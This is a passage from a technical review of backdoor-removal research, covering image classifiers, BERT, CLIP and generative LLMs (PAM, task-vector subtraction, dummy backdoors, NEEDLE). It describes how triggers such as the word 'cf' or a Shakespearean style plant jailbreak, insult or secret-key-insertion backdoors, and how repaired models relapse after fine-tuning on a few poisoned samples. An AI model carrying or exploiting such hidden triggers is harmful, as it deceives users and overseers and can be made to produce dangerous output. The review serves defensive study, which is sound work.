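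Retuning requires someone to train the repaired model on poisoned data, which could happen if a user later adapts the model to a new task. Min and colleagues also describe an attack that leaves the weights unchanged and adds a small learned change to each triggered image. It raised the ASR of repaired models by 66 percentage points on average. The attack's training objective uses the outputs of a retuned copy, which someone with only query access couldn't make, although they present the attack as requiring only queries to the model. When they applied the learned changes to models repaired by other methods, the average ASR was 32.1%, which is probably a better guide to the practical threat.

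### Moving further from the backdoored model

To explain why backdoors return, Min and colleagues (2024) mixed the weights of each repaired model $W_1$ with those of the original backdoored model $W_0$:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1.$$

The mixture is the repaired model at $t=1$ and the backdoored model at $t=0$. With exact purification, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once that share passed about half. Those repairs had stopped as soon as the ASR was low, at a point where a few training steps could restore the backdoor.

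Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), keeps pushing past that point. It reconstructs a trigger with BTI-DBF and trains on clean images and altered ones, all with correct labels. Before each update, it takes a trial step of length $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model:

$$\tilde W=W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|}.$$

The method computes the gradient at $\tilde W$, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies it to $W$. It therefore keeps correcting the model after the model's own attack success rate (ASR) has become low.

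In the test from the table, PAM left an ASR of 2.2% before retuning and 4.6% afterwards, when the CA was 92.4%. The results were similar at a poisoning rate of 10% and on two other networks. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR rose from 1.56% to 7.48%, although the figure given in the paper's text is less than 4.5% for all three datasets.

PAM's step size is a weak point because Min and colleagues chose it separately for each attack on CIFAR-10, using 0.5 for Blend and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and LC. A defender doesn't know which attack to prepare for. Min and colleagues suggest choosing the step size so that clean accuracy stays above a limit such as 92%, and report that the results change little once the step size exceeds 0.3.

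PAM also depends on BTI-DBF to reconstruct the trigger, and BTI-DBF begins by separating clean features from the rest. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that this dependence limits PAM when the clean and backdoor tasks are entangled. When they repeated the retuning test on models repaired with BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU, the ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models were resistant to retuning.

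They propose that for a backdoor to be removed completely, the unlearning task should align with the backdoor task and be orthogonal to the clean task. Their method, BI-BAU, tries to achieve this by generating altered images that imitate the backdoor's features but keep the main content of the original. They report that it also works against entangled attacks and keeps the attack success rate low after retuning.

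The condition is easiest to meet when the two tasks are already separate. If we represent each task by a direction, an update can align perfectly with the backdoor direction and be orthogonal to the clean one only if the two are at right angles. At an angle of 60 degrees, the best update orthogonal to the clean direction has a cosine of 0.87 with the backdoor direction. At 20 degrees, the cosine is only 0.34, so most of each step would lie outside the backdoor direction. Better training images can help a defender find the right direction, but they can't remove overlap already in the weights.

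Two other studies from 2026 found the same kind of relapse in larger models. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), one pass over five poisoned examples raised a repaired low-rank adapter's ASR from 0% to 100%. The base model without the adapter and an adapter trained only on harmless data both stayed at 0%, so the relapse came from what the repair had left behind.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that models repaired with fine-pruning and another pruning method regained a high attack success rate (ASR) from as few as 50 poisoned samples. Its own method, OrthoPurify, removes directions in the weights that the backdoor has taken over. After that repair, the ASR rose much more slowly as the number of poisoned samples grew to 500.

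## Does the separation work in language models and other large pretrained models?

Most of the evidence for exposure comes from small image classifiers. Li and colleagues (2024) also tested it on BERT, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, which they fine-tuned as a text classifier. It worked less well on text than on images. Models that generate text instead of choosing a label raise further problems, and researchers have mostly used other methods to address them.

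### Text classifiers

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data in four datasets: film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, Twitter posts, and news items on four topics from AG's News. Their six attacks differ in the trigger or in how it is planted. BadNet-RW inserts the rare word "cf", BadNet-SL inserts a whole sentence, Syntactic changes the sentence structure, and SOS combines several ordinary words. RIPPLE and layer-wise poisoning (LWP) also use "cf", but the attacker changes the training procedure as well as the data.

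The defence was clean unlearning followed by Recover-Pruning. Li and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning on 500 clean samples and with ONION, which leaves the model unchanged and deletes input words to which a language model assigns very low probability. The table shows averages over the six attacks.

| Dataset | ASR, ONION | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, exposure and Recover-Pruning | CA, fine-tuning | CA, exposure and Recover-Pruning |
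|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 41.35% | 43.12% | 24.09% | 86.69% | 88.67% |
| IMDB | 40.13% | 23.12% | 21.93% | 87.57% | 90.94% |
| Twitter | 64.40% | 33.75% | 16.98% | 90.65% | 93.51% |
| AG's News | 45.51% | 22.94% | 18.67% | 89.69% | 91.09% |

Exposure gave the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) on every dataset, but the remaining 17% to 24% is far above the 1.37% it left on CIFAR-10. It did worst against LWP on three datasets, leaving an ASR of 41.47% on SST-2, 38.24% on IMDB and 39.18% on AG's News. ONION left a lower ASR against LWP on all three (14% to 23%), since deleting "cf" from the input is enough.

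Much of the lead over fine-tuning also comes from LWP, which fine-tuning left at 99.34% on SST-2. Excluding LWP, the SST-2 averages are 31.9% for fine-tuning and 20.6% for exposure. On IMDB they are 18.5% and 18.7%, so exposure has no advantage there.

Some of the remaining ASR may not come from the backdoor. SST-2 has only two labels, so any misclassified input from the non-target class gets the target label. With a clean accuracy (CA) of 89%, this would happen to roughly 11% of such inputs without any trigger. BadNet-RW's remaining ASR of 13.97% is only slightly higher. On AG's News, a misclassified input can get any of three wrong labels, so ordinary mistakes would explain an ASR of only about 3%.

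Exposure is also hard to judge with only two labels. On SST-2 and IMDB, clean unlearning sharply reduced accuracy for four of the attacks, while ASR hardly changed. But a two-class model that misclassifies 90% of non-target inputs after unlearning has an ASR of 90% even if the trigger no longer has any effect. Exposure curves for AG's News would be better evidence.

In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked for separation in the features of text classifiers, including LLaMA and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. In a BERT model with a rare-word backdoor, clean and triggered inputs were mixed in the first layer but formed distinct clusters by the fifth. Their detector measures how far an input's features are from clean ones in the three layers that best separate the ordinary classes. It also checks whether a single direction dominates the changes from layer to layer.

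The detector's average AUROC was 98.1% across three datasets, four attacks and four models, but results varied between models. With a threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs, it missed 0.44% of rare-word triggers on Qwen but 32% on LLaMA. Hu and colleagues then train a low-rank adapter to move the model's predictions on flagged inputs away from the original ones, while keeping predictions on clean inputs correct. This is the opposite of clean unlearning, and it only works once triggered inputs have appeared.

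Someone who fine-tunes a language model on suspect data can separate the backdoor earlier. *Setting the Trap* (2023) proposes attaching a small module, called a honeypot, to the pretrained network. The honeypot serves the same purpose as the shortcut branch in image models. It quickly overfits the poisoned samples while barely learning the real task, so the main network can learn mainly from the clean samples.

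### Subtracting a backdoor from the weights

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task. Adding it to a model can add the skill, and subtracting it can remove the skill. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues treat the backdoor as such a task. They fine-tune the backdoored model $\theta_b$ a little further on triggered images with the target label, which gives $\theta_{b+t}$, and then subtract the change:

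$$v=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,\qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_b-\alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction, and they choose it on validation data.

The toy model from earlier had a weight of 4 for dog evidence and 6 for the trigger, so a dog image with the trigger had a margin of $4-6=-2$ and got the target label. Suppose the defender fine-tunes it on triggered images from nine classes, all labelled "plane". Every image raises the trigger weight, but only the dog images lower the dog weight. If the trigger weight rises by 0.9, the dog weight falls by about 0.1, so $v=(-0.1,\,0.9)$.

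Subtracting $v$ once gives weights of 4.1 and 5.1, and the triggered dog still gets the target label. With $\alpha=5$ the weights are 4.5 and 1.5, the margin is 3, and the model classifies the image as a dog. With $\alpha=10$ the trigger weight is $-3$, so the trigger counts against the target label. In a real network, such a large subtraction would also change many weights that the model uses on clean inputs.

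Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this on CLIP. In their first test, they fine-tuned only its image encoder on three datasets, with 3% of the training images poisoned. With 2,000 triggered images, subtraction reduced the average ASR from over 91% to under 2% for each combination of dataset and attack, and CA fell by 1.1 to 3.8 points.

In a larger test, they planted backdoors in all of CLIP using 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. To test the case where the defender doesn't know the trigger, they used DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes the encoder produce similar embeddings for different images. They stamped this pattern on clean images as a substitute for the real triggered data. The table shows ASR, then CA on ImageNet, for the larger of two CLIP models (ViT-L/14). BadCLIP is a patch attack optimised for CLIP.

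| Attack | Before | Known trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.93% / 74.89% | 0.14% / 74.16% | 15.28% / 74.26% |
| Blended | 99.94% / 74.76% | 0.19% / 74.25% | 1.20% / 73.68% |
| WaNet | 99.80% / 74.76% | 0.19% / 74.08% | 0.00% / 74.42% |
| BadCLIP | 99.97% / 74.83% | 0.14% / 72.67% | DECREE does not find it |

When the trigger is known, the method removes the backdoor almost completely with little loss of accuracy. Removal with a reconstructed trigger is less reliable. On the smaller CLIP model, it lowered accuracy by up to 5.8 points, although the ASR stayed below 1% for the same three attacks.

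The known-trigger results are good evidence that clean and backdoor functions can be separated in a large pretrained model. CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes on 100,000 clean pairs, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4 to 6 points on the larger model and still left BadCLIP with an attack success rate of 73.63%. It also reduced accuracy on tasks outside the test. On the smaller model with a BadNets backdoor, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 63.84% to 48.38% after CleanCLIP, while subtraction left it at 63.89%.

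Abdelraheem and colleagues took the vector from a model trained on ImageNet and subtracted it from a model trained on SUN397, a scene dataset. The two models shared a BadNets trigger but had different target labels. The ASR still fell from 91.20% to 0.99%, which suggests that the vector captures how the model responds to the trigger and not just the trigger's link to one label. The separation was less clean for Blended, where the same transfer reduced CA from 74.81% to 62.91%.

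### What changes when the model writes text

A generative language model has no short list of labels. It writes a response $y$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss on a prompt $x$ is

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, define removal for such models with two conditions. If $T(x)$ is the prompt with the trigger added and $\theta'$ are the repaired weights, then

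$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid T(x))\approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x).$$

The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and ordinary prompts as it did before the repair. The clean function is therefore everything the model does with ordinary prompts, including arithmetic, coding, conversation and refusing dangerous requests.

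This makes clean unlearning harder to apply. Li and colleagues didn't test language models beyond BERT classifiers, and the studies of generative models described below don't include clean unlearning in their comparisons. The next three paragraphs therefore give expectations rather than measured results.

Five hundred images give about 50 examples of each CIFAR-10 class, but 500 prompts cover only a small part of what a language model can do. Gradient ascent on those prompts lowers the probability of particular reference answers. If the model's wording changes but the underlying skill remains, ascent would expose little. The model could also lose grammar and vocabulary that all its tasks share. That would harm the backdoor too, because an attacker who wants malicious code or a detailed harmful answer needs a model that can still write. The all-to-all attack on images also depends on abilities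 the model uses for clean inputs. A backdoor that produces one fixed phrase should survive better.

The stopping rule has no obvious equivalent in language models either. Llama 3.1 chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so a uniform guess gives a loss of 11.8 per token, compared with 2.3 for ten classes. The model's text would become useless long before the loss got that high. A defender would need to decide which abilities to test and how far performance on each should fall.

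Finally, the backdoor may have no single target output to identify. If the trigger makes a model comply with dangerous requests, the wording of its responses differs with every prompt, so the most common output reveals little. Even a fixed response could be missed if it is a refusal, which could look like ordinary caution, whereas an insult might show up as a repeated phrase.

Even with a list of labels, a defender can misidentify the attacker's target. When Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstructed a trigger for the SIG attack on CLIP, the backdoored model labelled the patched images "television", although the attacker's target was "banana". The original clean CLIP also labelled them "television", so the reconstructed trigger had exploited an existing bias. The researchers found the real target by checking which class's scores differed most between the two models, which requires a clean copy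 of the model.

There is some measured evidence that edits based on narrow data can damage general ability. Gradient ascent on triggered image-caption pairs removed CLIP's backdoors after one or two passes, but further passes often reduced clean accuracy sharply. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies backdoors that give a model's answers a positive or negative slant. It finds that removing them by changing the model itself tends to make the model less useful, and suggests that the backdoor behaviour is hard to separate from behaviour the model needs. That seems plausible for slanted answers, because they are fluent and mostly relevant.

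### Planting a second backdoor

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of triggered examples by having the defender plant a dummy backdoor with a known trigger. The defender can then train the dummy backdoor away, which should also remove the unknown backdoor if both use the same internal mechanisms.

Iwahana and colleagues tested whether backdoors share internal mechanisms by measuring the average change in a model's activations when they added each trigger. They compared pairs of jailbreak backdoors, which make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean style. The researchers acknowledge that part of this similarity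 may arise because the backdoors produce similar outputs.

Similarly, the backdoor in a Llama model tested in the same paper already responded to more than its own trigger. The trigger was a random string, but the model complied with 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", which it had never seen as a trigger, compared with 5% of harmful requests without any trigger.

To repair the model, the defender first fine-tunes it on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on harmful requests without it, paired with refusals. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with refusals. The table shows the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B, where an attack counts as successful if the answer contains no refusal. BEEAR is a defence that trains the model to respond safely even when its internal representations are disturbed.

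| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 8.08% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 58.59% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 16.16% | 2.02% |

Fine-tuning on refusals is the most useful comparison, because it also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests but has no dummy trigger. It did much worse, so the dummy backdoor does more than make the model generally cautious. However, the test used only 99 prompts per attack, so 1.01% is a single prompt.

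Iwahana and colleagues measured usefulness by having GPT-4o score answers from 0 to 10. The Llama models scored 5.0 to 5.3 before the repair and 5.2 to 5.4 afterwards. BEEAR reduced the random-string model's score to 1.59. The dummy method lowered Mistral-7B's average score from 4.6 to 4.1.

The defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. A dummy backdoor that produced an insult did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. Defenders could plant several dummies for different tasks, but this would take more training and might harm the model. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who designs a backdoor with unusual activation changes to avoid the overlap.

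### Removing a direction but keeping refusals

Researchers have also tried to find the backdoor inside the model and edit it directly. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) did this in GPT-2 models with up to 355 million parameters, replacing individual modules with engineered substitutes to see which ones carried the backdoor. Kim and colleagues instead look for a single direction. At each layer, they subtract the average activations for ordinary prompts from those for triggered prompts, remove the part along the ordinary average, and scale the result to length 1 to get the backdoor direction $b$.

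Projecting $b$ out of the weights, as Karayalçin and colleagues did in vision transformers, removes most of the backdoor. But $b$ overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so the projection also weakens refusals. In image classifiers, Yu's projection similarly lowered accuracy on the target class.

Kim and colleagues therefore estimate four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, and take the part of $b$ that lies outside them:

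$$u=(I-RR^\top)\,b,\qquad W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

After this edit, the weights write nothing along $b$, and what they write along the refusal directions stays the same.

An invented example shows the difference. Let $b=(0.8,\,0.6)$, let the only refusal direction be $(0,1)$, and let one column of the weights be $(1,\,2)$. The column's component along $b$ is $0.8+1.2=2$. Ordinary projection subtracts $2b$ and leaves $(-0.6,\,0.8)$, which has no component along $b$, but the refusal component falls from 2 to 0.8. In the new method, $u=(0.8,\,0)$ and the edit gives $(-1.5,\,2)$. The component along $b$ is again zero, since $-1.2+1.2=0$, and the refusal component is still 2.

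The drawback is a larger edit, with a length of 2.5 instead of 2. The closer $b$ lies to the refusal directions, the smaller $u$ becomes and the larger the edit has to be.

The method, NEEDLE, applies this edit from layer 12 to layer 34 while correcting small shifts in the refusal components. Kim and colleagues tested it on two models with about 4 billion parameters, using two types of trigger and three target behaviours: an insult, a fixed refusal and the insertion of a secret key into code. The table shows averages over the six attacks. Capability is measured as the relative loss on tests of areas such as general knowledge and mathematics, so a negative value is a gain.

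| Defence | Needs the trigger | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Qwen | Capability lost, Gemma | Capability lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.50% | 99.08% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | No | 69.25% | 65.42% | −0.77% | −2.00% |
| CROW | No | 5.00% | 63.25% | 14.80% | 4.49% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.58% | 27.75% | −1.64% | −3.89% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger and clean answers | Yes | 29.42% | 29.58% | −0.70% | −1.90% |
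| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.48% | 0.72% |

Only the last two rows are a fair comparison, because those defenders know the trigger. NEEDLE also changed ordinary answers less than fine-tuning with the trigger did. Kim and colleagues measured this change with the KL divergence, which is zero when a model's next-token probabilities stay the same. For NEEDLE it was 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, and for fine-tuning it was 0.50 and 0.55. The fine-tuned models scored slightly better on the capability tests, so such tests can miss large changes in how a model answers.

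Protecting the refusal directions made a clear difference. For one insult backdoor on Gemma, plain projection increased the share of harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.8. On Qwen, the share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.7 points over the six attacks, but only because it fell by 28.5 points for one attack. It rose by an average of 1.2 points over the other five.

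NEEDLE did worst when the attacker's target was a refusal, leaving ASRs of 11.5% and 15.5% for the two triggers on Qwen. In this case, the backdoor and the behaviour the defender wants to keep use mostly the same directions. Fine-tuning with the trigger reduced the ASR to 0.5% for both triggers but increased harmful responses by about 18 percentage points, compared with about 2 for NEEDLE.
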